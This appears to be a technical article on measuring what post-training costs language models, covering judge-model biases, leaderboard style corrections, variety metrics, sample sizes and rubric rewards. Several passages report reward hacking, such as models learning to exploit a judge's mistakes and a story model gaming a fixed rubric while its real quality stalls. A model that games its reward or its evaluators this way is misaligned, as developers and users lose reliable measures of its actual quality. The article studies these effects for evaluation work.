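When Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, none favored either position by more than 0.04. Order mattered more when the answers differed. Soumik asked for each verdict in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. With a minimal prompt, 33% of Claude's results were ties, though Claude may have called some of those a tie in both orders. A prompt that required step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria cut the share of ties to 12.5%. Claude agreed with human preferences 58% of the time when asked once with the minimal prompt, and 69.5% of the time when asked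 in both orders with the fuller prompt.

Soumik advises against swapping the order of the answers on tests where one is clearly better, because doing so lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one such test from 73% to 62%. However, a tie is never the correct verdict on that test, so every tie counted as an error. A judge that picks the right answer in only one of the two orders hasn't really identified it, so the lower figure seems a fairer measure of its ability.

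### Correcting for length and style

Developers can't remove length and formatting from real answers as easily as from test pairs, so leaderboards estimate their effect statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced Arena's version in August 2024. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models and adds a term for style:

P(left answer wins) = σ(b_left − b_right + g · z).

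Here b is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the effect of style on votes. The ordinary ranking leaves out g · z. Adding it takes four steps:

1. For every vote, record the two models, the winner, and the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases.
2. Divide the length difference by the total length of both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33.
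3. Run a logistic regression of the winner on the models' identities and the style differences. This estimates all the strengths and style effects together.
4. Rank the models by b alone.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers average 700 tokens while B's average 300. The ordinary ranking puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The length difference is 400/1,000 = 0.4. If the length coefficient g is 0.8, length accounts for 0.32 of the lead and leaves 0.09, so A would win about 52% of votes if the answers were equally long. The regression can separate length from strength because the length difference varies between prompts. If A wins more often on the prompts where its answer is much longer, the estimate of g goes up.

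AlpacaEval's length-controlled score uses a judge model's choices to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

On Arena, length had a larger effect than any other style feature. After the 2024 correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. The method is still in use. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also controls for loading time.

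Some longer answers deserve to win because they explain more, so the correction can discount quality along with style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate quality from style.

Arena's optional factuality ranking puts 75% of the weight on human votes and 25% on which answer's claims are more likely to be true. As the weight on facts increases, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rise or hold steady, Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 falls sharply. The ranking doesn't help with stories about bears, because Arena doesn't fact-check invented details. When neither answer contains a checkable claim, only the human vote counts.

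Neither correction deals with developers choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting some companies test models privately and report scores selectively. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed part of the criticism. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. These later votes reduce the effect of early luck on the score.

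### Whether judges learn a taste for predictable writing

Judge models also seem to favor their own work. In September 2026, Arena reported that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. If people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose it in 68%. Part of the reason could be that a model's own phrasing is easy for it to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites evidence that judge models score predictable text higher than people do, whoever wrote it.

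If post-training strengthened this preference, models would write more predictably and judges would score them higher for it. A developer would then see scores rise as the writing became less varied. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, using checkpoints from each training stage as both writers and judges.

Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The other family's base model, which had no training in common with the writer, then assigned a probability to every token in each story. The surprise score is the average of −log(probability) per token, so more predictable stories score lower. Stories from Zephyr's base model scored 2.105, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% per token. After SFT the score was 1.581, corresponding to about 21%. OLMo-2's stories also became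 more predictable, but by less.

The checkpoints then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each pair in both orders, asked which story was better, and recorded the probability the judge gave each answer. They regressed this probability on the differences in surprise and length between the two stories. A negative slope in the table means the judge preferred the more predictable story.

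| Checkpoint | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Slope on surprise as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | −24.0% | +0.076 |

The pairs that OLMo-2 judged typically differed in surprise by 0.4. At that difference, the base model's slope of −0.057 made it about 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, and the final model's slope made it about 2.8 points more likely. Training added only half a point, and Zephyr moved in the opposite direction. Ten prompts give imprecise estimates, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated the largest shift toward predictable writing that is consistent with the data. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.7 points on an average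 pair and about 5 on the pairs that differ most. OLMo-2's small initial preference could therefore still have roughly doubled, and ten prompts may be too few for this bound to be reliable.

The stories in each pair also came from different training stages. Later stories were more predictable but may have been better in other ways, so a judge's preference for those qualities could have cancelled out a dislike of predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make fairer pairs by raising the sampling temperature of Zephyr's final model. This made its stories less predictable but sometimes incoherent, as when a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries". They read eight pairs blind, some made this way and some another way, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge may therefore be right to favor the more predictable story when the alternative makes no sense.

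The results are some evidence against one source of narrowing in small models, but they may not apply to the much larger models that developers use as judges in 2026. They also don't measure self-preference, because no checkpoint judged stories written by models from its own family.

### Scrambled stories and the word "creative"

Before interpreting any preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. They set the pass mark at 80% of 60 pairs.

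| Checkpoint | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 98% | 40% |

Every checkpoint passed when asked which story was better, but all five trained ones failed when asked which was more creative, and changing the prompt format didn't help. Most tended to answer "A" whichever order the stories came in, which gives a score near 50%. Zephyr's SFT model instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

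Other weaknesses appeared even with the better wording. The judges identified stories written for a different prompt only 50–70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training also made length affect their judgments more, though OLMo-2 increasingly favored shorter stories and Zephyr longer ones. A larger judge would probably recognize scrambled text under either wording, but a developer can test this in a few minutes.

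### Testing a judge before using it

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for testing a judge on the prompts and the exact question that a developer plans to use.

1. **Damaged copies.** Pair good answers with copies whose words are scrambled or whose endings are missing, and with good answers to other prompts. A strong judge should get nearly all of these right, so harder damage is more informative, such as a bear story in which the seal disappears halfway through.
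2. **Both orders.** Ask for every verdict twice, with the answers swapped, and report how often it changes. A judge that often reverses its verdict needs a clearer question or more reasoning before it answers.
3. **Length-matched pairs.** Check accuracy on pairs of similar length. For their own pairs, Nik Khah and Bahreini allowed the longer story to be at most 1.25 times the length of the shorter. Then add padded copies, which the judge shouldn't prefer, and shortened copies that leave out something important, which it should reject.
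4. **Conflicts between style and substance.** *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses pairs in which the wrong answer has professional formatting and the right one is plain text. For stories, the developer can add headings and bold type to the weaker one.
5. **Agreement with experts.** Have at least two experts compare answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them. Set aside some of their comparisons while adjusting the judge's prompt, and use only those for the final test. Report who the experts were and how often they agreed with each other. If they agree on 75% of pairs, a judge that agrees with them on 72% is doing well. With 200 pairs, a result of 72% is uncertain by about six points either way.

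The expert set should include answers from the newest checkpoint, since training may have taught the model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

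## Measuring what a training run has lost

A judge that passes these tests can compare two stories, but its comparisons don't show whether a checkpoint's answers have become more alike or whether the model still follows requests for a different style. The procedure below measures quality, variety and steerability separately.

1. Before training, collect a few hundred open-ended prompts that resemble real requests, and keep them out of the training data.
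2. Gather answers to these prompts from the base model, the previous release and, where possible, people.
3. Decide how large a loss would be acceptable on each measure, and write the limits down.
4. At each checkpoint, sample at least ten answers per prompt, always with the same instructions, temperature and length limit.
5. For quality, have the judge compare the answers with the previous release's. For variety, compare the checkpoint's answers to each prompt with one another. For steerability, ask for two opposite styles or viewpoints, and count a success only if the model manages both.
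6. Report the results next to the mathematics and coding scores from the same checkpoint.

A developer who sets the limits after seeing the results can always find limits that the checkpoint meets.

Comparing the post-trained model with its base model shows the total effect of post-training. If variety has fallen from the base model's level, a comparison with human text helps to show whether the fall is a real loss. A comparison with the previous release is the best guide to what users will notice.

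The developer also needs results from the checkpoint where the run started. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with GRPO and, separately, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the shortest of its own correct solutions. On 100 hard competition problems, the GRPO model did better on the first attempt. But the rejection-sampling model had fallen about 3 points below the starting checkpoint, and the GRPO model's score was statistically indistinguishable from the checkpoint's. Without the starting score, GRPO's lead would have looked like an improvement over the checkpoint.

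### Measures of variety

Embedding distance, which Karouzos and colleagues used to track Olmo 3, is the measure that takes the least compute. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers.

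The average distance between stories rises more slowly as variety grows. If a model divides many stories evenly among unrelated plots, the average is 0.5 for two plots, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) propose a measure of the effective number of different stories, which would be 2, 4 and 8 in these cases.

To see how it works, take four bear stories. The first two are identical, the last two are identical, and the two pairs have nothing in common. These are their similarities:

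| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Story 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing every entry by the number of stories, 4, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to one. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) The matrix turns the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 0.5. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives another 0.5. The vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both become zero, so the other two eigenvalues are 0. The Vendi score is

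exp(−Σ λ ln λ) = exp(−0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5) = exp(ln 2) = 2,

where λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. This is the formula for the effective number of plots, with eigenvalues in place of each plot's share, so nobody has to sort the stories into plots first.

Real embeddings rarely give two answers to the same prompt a similarity of 0. If the similarity between the two pairs were 0.7, the eigenvalues would be 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0, and the score would fall to 1.53. Sixteen stories with sixteen different plots would score only 3.9 if every pair of stories had a similarity of 0.7. A Vendi score is therefore not a literal count of ideas. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same embedding model and the same number of answers.

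*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in a setting called the order. Lower orders give rare answers more weight, and the original score has order 1. If 80 of 100 bear stories are identical and the other 20 are unlike anything else in the set, the score is about 18 at order 0.1, 3.0 at order 1 and 1.25 at infinite order. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring variety and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Infinite order suits a developer who worries that one plot is taking over, because the score in this example then depends only on how common that plot is.

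For advice, it may matter more whether answers disagree than how much their wording differs. A language model trained to detect contradictions can check every pair of answers, and the measure is the share of pairs that conflict. An answer that says "take the job" conflicts with one that says "turn it down", whatever else they say. The measure doesn't suit fiction, because a story about a lonely seal doesn't contradict a story about a dishonest one. On factual questions, two contradictory answers can't both be right, so fewer contradictions may be an improvement.

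People can also sort the answers into groups and count the groups. This is slow, but it comes closest to measuring what matters to a teacher who wants thirty different stories, provided the sorters agree on what makes two stories different.

### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names count as one answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix. Its errors can build up because it compares each new answer with every group it has found so far. The resulting counts are better for comparing models than for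 measuring exactly how many different answers a model gave.

The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers wrote and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, a model gives ten separate answers. The first score is the number of distinct answers among them. The second, utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes that a user who has read an answer asks for another 80% of the time, so later answers count for less, and repeats count for nothing. Suppose the first answer has a quality of 8 out of 10, the third has a quality of 6, and the other eight are repeats. The utility is

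0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × (8 + 0.8² × 6) ≈ 2.7.

If all ten answers were different and had a quality of 8, it would be 8.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.7 | 4.6 |

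Newer models have replaced all of these, but comparing the two smallest still shows why variety and quality need separate scores. Llama 3.2 gave the most distinct answers, but its utility was far lower than Gemma 2's because its answers were worse. The quality scores came from a reward model, so they may share the biases of the rewards used in training.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers were more varied than most models'. They all worked or studied at one university, so a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers. But the three models tested roughly matched the human group when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. The models could therefore give other answers, but seldom did so in separate conversations. A developer can measure variety both within one conversation and across separate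 ones, since a user who asks for another story has a different experience from thirty teachers who each ask for one.

It is less clear that a model's answers should vary as much as those of a group of people. One person asked repeatedly for the best car would keep naming the same one, while eight people might name eight different cars. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that consistency may be better for some requests, especially legal or medical ones. The acceptable loss of variety should therefore depend on the prompt.

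### "Artificial Hivemind" and the similarity of different ideas

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infinity-Chat, a larger source of prompts built from real conversations. The dataset has 26,070 open-ended requests in 17 categories. About 58% are for creative content and 15% for ideas, so it is a useful guide to the mix of prompts a developer should test.

Jiang and colleagues gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71–0.82 between pairs of models. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

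The dataset also includes 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair. Scores from reward models and judge models matched the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is unavoidable because random variation between raters makes small differences in quality harder to detect. But a developer comparing two good checkpoints faces these same cases.

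A similarity of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests usually have a similarity of 0.1–0.2, which Jiang and colleagues describe as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using answers from 43 of the original models to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

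| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| To the same request, with any ideas | Not reported | 61% |

The ranges come from two ways of deciding which answers had different ideas. The 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity they measured therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and format. But pairs of answers overall exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. This convergence also persists in newer models. Across 15 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between metaphors that the same model wrote on the same topic.

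Labelling the ideas directly gave a clearer result. Of 750 metaphors about time from the 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, compared with 90.2% of the original models' answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has human answers to the same prompt, so it is unknown whether the models' answers are narrower than human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them. For stories, a developer could compare against human writing from the Reddit forum behind *LitBench*, using only stories posted before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

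A rise in an embedding score doesn't guarantee more ideas, either. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective number of dimensions among all the models' answers, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labels were also uncertain, because the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to roughly 40%.

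A developer can reduce this uncertainty by having people judge whether a few hundred pairs of answers express the same idea, then checking which automatic measure best matches their judgments. Schaeffer and colleagues say that no measure has yet passed such a test at the scale of current claims about how similar models are.

### How many comparisons a win rate needs

Suppose readers prefer the new checkpoint's stories to the previous release's only 45% of the time. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two are equally good. The number of independent comparisons needed is about

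(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison when each side is equally likely to win, and 0.05 is the difference between 45% and 50%. Halving that difference would quadruple the number of comparisons needed.

Judge errors also increase the number of comparisons needed, because they pull the measured win rate toward 50%. If the judge agrees with readers on 70% of story pairs, a true win rate of 45% appears as 48%. Detecting that 2-point difference from 50% takes 4,900 comparisons.

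Comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, because a checkpoint that handles a prompt badly will tend to lose all of them. If each prompt has m comparisons, and the results for one prompt have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many comparisons as it would if they were all independent. With eight comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, that is 2.4 times as many, or about 1,880 comparisons on 236 prompts. At this correlation, the developer needs at least about 157 prompts, however many answers it samples for each.

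The uncertainty estimate has to reflect this too. In their test on hard problems, Rath and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of problems, keeping all the results for each problem together, and recalculated the difference each time. The spread of these differences shows how much the result depends on which problems were in the test. The same method works for story prompts.

A test with 50 comparisons would miss most losses, so failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there was none. To show that a checkpoint is good enough, the developer should set a minimum acceptable win rate and require the whole range of plausible win rates to lie above it. With a minimum of 45% and about 620 independent comparisons, a checkpoint that is as good as the one it is compared with has an 80% chance of passing, while one whose true win rate is 45% has a 5% chance.

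### Losses that vary by task

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, applied a stricter version of this rule to DPO. Final accuracy on each task had to be within 5 points of the starting accuracy, and the whole 90% interval around the average change had to be within 5 points of zero. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on 549 preference pairs, mostly about company filings. Yuan set the 5-point limit after seeing pilot results for two of the runs.

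The model had to extract details from a filing, write an instruction for a software tool, and sort questions into five categories.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| Writing tool instructions | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −5.3 to −2.0 |
| Sorting questions | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −34.9 to −25.5 |

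Only extraction met the limit. The average loss on tool instructions was under 5 points, but the interval reached −5.3, so Yuan couldn't rule out a loss of more than 5 points. Averaging all three tasks would have given a loss of 11 points, which isn't close to the loss on any one of them.

The preference pairs included tool instructions but not the other two tasks. Extraction survived without being in the pairs, so missing training data can't be the whole explanation. Yuan suggests that the preferred answers, which were mostly long and analytical, interfered most with the one-label answers needed for sorting. This is a guess based on only three tasks.

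Yuan also shows how a scoring rule can produce a false loss. Partway through training, accuracy on extraction seemed to fall to 62%. Nearly all the new errors were answers such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 99% once the scoring program treated these as the same. Reading a sample of the failed answers would quickly reveal such a problem.

The measured loss also depended on when accuracy was tested and on the number of runs. Accuracy on sorting fell to an average of 59% partway through training and then recovered slightly. At the end, it ranged from 49% to 77% across the eight runs, so a single run could have suggested a loss of anywhere from 17 to 45 points. The study tested one small model on three tasks, all with correct answers. Its method is a good one for testing writing and advice, but its results don't show how much a model would lose on them.

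### What pass@k leaves out

Developers sometimes use pass@k with a large k to check whether mathematics training has reduced the variety of a model's solutions. But pass@k depends only on how often the model is right, not on which methods it uses. Two models that each solve a problem half the time have a pass@8 of 99.6% on it, even if one always uses the same method and the other uses five.

Rath and colleagues demonstrated this with their two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The table gives results on 100 school mathematics problems.

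| Measure | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Change in different final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Unique three-word sequences in correct solutions | 44% | 51% |

At 8 and 32 attempts, the models were indistinguishable, although the number of different final answers had moved in opposite directions. But that number is a poor measure of useful variety, because each problem has only one right answer. The last row is better evidence because it covers only correct solutions. GRPO's solutions were about 15% less varied in wording, and the gap remained after Rath and colleagues cut all the solutions to the same length. However, different wording doesn't necessarily mean different methods, and this row comes from only two training runs of each kind.

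The same thing can happen after release. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of deployed AI agents whose accuracy stayed at 86–88% over five checks while the variety of their output fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Similar answers and false confidence

A loss of variety can also matter to someone who wants only one correct answer. Some applications estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times. They treat the model as confident if the answers agree, and can warn the user or pass the question to a person if they differ. This method stops working if training makes the model repeat an answer whether it is right or wrong.

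Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested this on 790 TruthfulQA questions. For 40% of them, all ten of a tuned model's answers fell into a single group. The method is useless on these questions because it gives them all the same uncertainty score.

In a direct comparison on Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. The effect was much weaker in other models, at 5.5% for a Llama model and 0.5% for a version of Tulu 3. The result also depends on how Liu grouped the answers. Grouping them by shared words gave the 40% figure, while grouping them by embeddings gave 79%. The lower figure seems safer because different ideas can have very similar embeddings.

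Liu also measured uncertainty from the probability the model gave each token, which takes only one answer. On the questions with a single group of answers, this method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. On school mathematics, it did so 72% of the time. Token probabilities therefore keep some information that repeated sampling loses, but not enough to rely on for TruthfulQA. A developer can check for the problem at each checkpoint by counting how often ten matching answers are wrong on questions with an answer key.

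### Text that is hard to read

Text can become harder to understand while its variety stays the same or rises. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include rare word combinations, long strings of nouns, related words that are far apart in a sentence, and lifeless subjects with verbs that normally describe living things, as in "the deadline ate my holiday".

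All nine models used rare combinations and these mismatched verbs more often than people did in film subtitles, programming forums and student essays. Most also placed related words farther apart and used longer strings of nouns. The human texts match the models' tasks only roughly, so Clark and colleagues also compared the models' text with a version translated into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording, and most of the difficult features became less common.

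Translation software tends to prefer common phrases, so some of this change would happen with any text. But word combinations changed little in text from the older Llama models and the Olmo base model. Among the Olmo models, the change was larger for Instruct and largest for Think, which suggests that post-training contributed.

Clark and colleagues propose that training for mathematics and code encourages dense text, because checkers don't reward clarity and long answers use up limited space. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn event data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, the model left out the optional word "that" over 98% of the time, and it also dropped the word in phrases it hadn't been trained on. The effect spread to only one of four unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model's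 grammar less like people's, but it doesn't show that this explains the style of Claude or GPT models.

The problem is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 for difficult features in 19 of 21 comparisons, and clearly lower in eight. A developer can easily run these counts at every checkpoint, but the study tested no readers, so the counts are best used as a warning. To measure the effect on readers, the developer would have people read answers from two checkpoints, time their reading, and test their comprehension. Word-based measures of variety can mislead here, because rare word combinations raise the score while making the text harder to follow.

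### Reporting losses beside gains

A developer who runs all these tests still has to present the results so that a large gain in mathematics doesn't distract from a loss elsewhere. The table shows an invented report on a new checkpoint, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Previous release | New checkpoint | Limit set in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 71% | 78% | No loss | Pass |
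| Share of readers who prefer the new stories | – | 49% (46–52%) | Above 45% | Pass |
| Distinct stories out of 10 | 4.1 | 2.6 (2.4–2.8) | At least 3.5 | Fail |
| Follows both of two opposite styles | 88% | 86% (81–91%) | At least 83% | Test more prompts |

The stories are about as good as before, but there are far fewer kinds. The developer might still release the model because of its mathematics, but would know that it had lost variety in its stories. An average of the four rows would hide this tradeoff.

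Research benchmarks have done little to encourage this kind of reporting. Zhang and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from two conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that over 90% judged models on a single answer to each prompt. Companies can also miss problems they don't measure, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy.

The natural place for such a table is the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Readers would need the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt, the sampling settings and the baselines to interpret the numbers. If the developer also published the sampled answers, other researchers could count them again when better measures appear. Schaeffer and colleagues could recheck the original time metaphors only because Jiang and colleagues had shared their models' answers.

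## Training methods meant to lose less

If a new checkpoint writes fewer kinds of story or no longer follows a requested style, its developer can change the reward, recast the task so software can check it, or change the training objective, the data or the prompt. Each approach suits some losses better than others, and most of the evidence comes from small models.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward can use a different list of criteria for each prompt. For a question about a new medicine, the criteria might be that the answer names the main side effects, warns against alcohol and explains when to see a doctor. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used such lists to set the reward in reinforcement learning. In their best version, a judge model reads the answer and the list, then returns a single score.

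Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*, a summary of the same work, reports that training on lists of criteria gave a score of 0.319 on HealthBench-1k, a set of medical conversations, compared with 0.249 for training on a judge's plain rating. HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so part of the gain may come from training and testing in the same format.

Checklists that give points for including something tend to make answers longer. Suppose a checklist gives one point for each of ten items, with no penalty for padding, and only six of the items matter to a particular patient. A 150-word answer that covers those six scores 6, while a 600-word answer that mentions all ten scores 10, even if its length keeps the patient from finding the warning about alcohol.

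*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes early tests at Meta in which researchers asked models to write a missing section of a research paper. Without a length limit, the models often wrote two or three times as much as the original author had, which tended to raise their rubric scores. The researchers then asked for sections within about 15% of the original length. Strong models could do this, but they spent much of their reasoning counting words.

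### Adding criteria during training

A model can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric in ways unrelated to length. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a fixed rubric for the reward. The model's reward kept rising while its win rate against the starting model stopped improving. Its stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

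Their alternative changes the rubric as training goes on:

1. Start with one criterion, such as whether the plot is clear.
2. Have the model write eight stories for a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair on that criterion.
3. Reward each story with the share of the other seven that it beat.
4. After 100 training steps, add another criterion. The newest one gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally.

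If the criteria so far are plot and then dialogue, a story that beats six of the seven others on dialogue and three on plot gets ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 0.64. The 100-step interval comes from a test in which the researchers trained models on one criterion at a time. Scores on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

The method makes two changes, which the researchers also tested separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's, and how much the trained model improved on HealthBench.

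| Rubric and scoring | Story win rate | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, one score per answer | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Growing rubric, one score per answer | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons account for most of the gain on stories, while the growing rubric accounts for most of the gain on medical questions. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because many medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists the side effects, are easy to check one answer at a time. A plot is much harder to score meaningfully without another story to compare it with.

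Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story in 70.5% of comparisons. This is much better evidence than a judge model's judgments, but the annotators compared the method only with the starting model, not with a fixed rubric. The order of the criteria may also matter. Across three random orders, the story win rate ranged from 74% to 81% on this benchmark, but from 51% to 72% on another.

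The method also kept 93% of the model's initial entropy, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric. This is encouraging, but entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, so the result doesn't show that the stories had more varied plots.

The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so a 13-item rubric eventually needs 364 comparisons for each prompt. With 16 stories, it would need 1,560.

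### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Better use of a rubric won't help if the rubric favors the wrong text. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote replacements of similar length, and both models also served as judges. When asked simply to pick the better section, with each pair shown in both orders, the judges preferred the AI text to the expert's original in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons. When they instead scored each section against a rubric generated in the usual way, the AI text scored higher every time.

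The rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper and penalized sections whose authors had left details out on purpose. A model trained on such a reward would learn to write more of these summaries.

The researchers' solution is to learn the rubric from good human writing. They don't edit the rubrics directly, since each paper needs its own. Instead, they improve the instructions that a language model follows when it writes one:

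1. Collect passages by expert writers, and have a model write a competing version of each.
2. Generate a rubric for each passage and score both versions.
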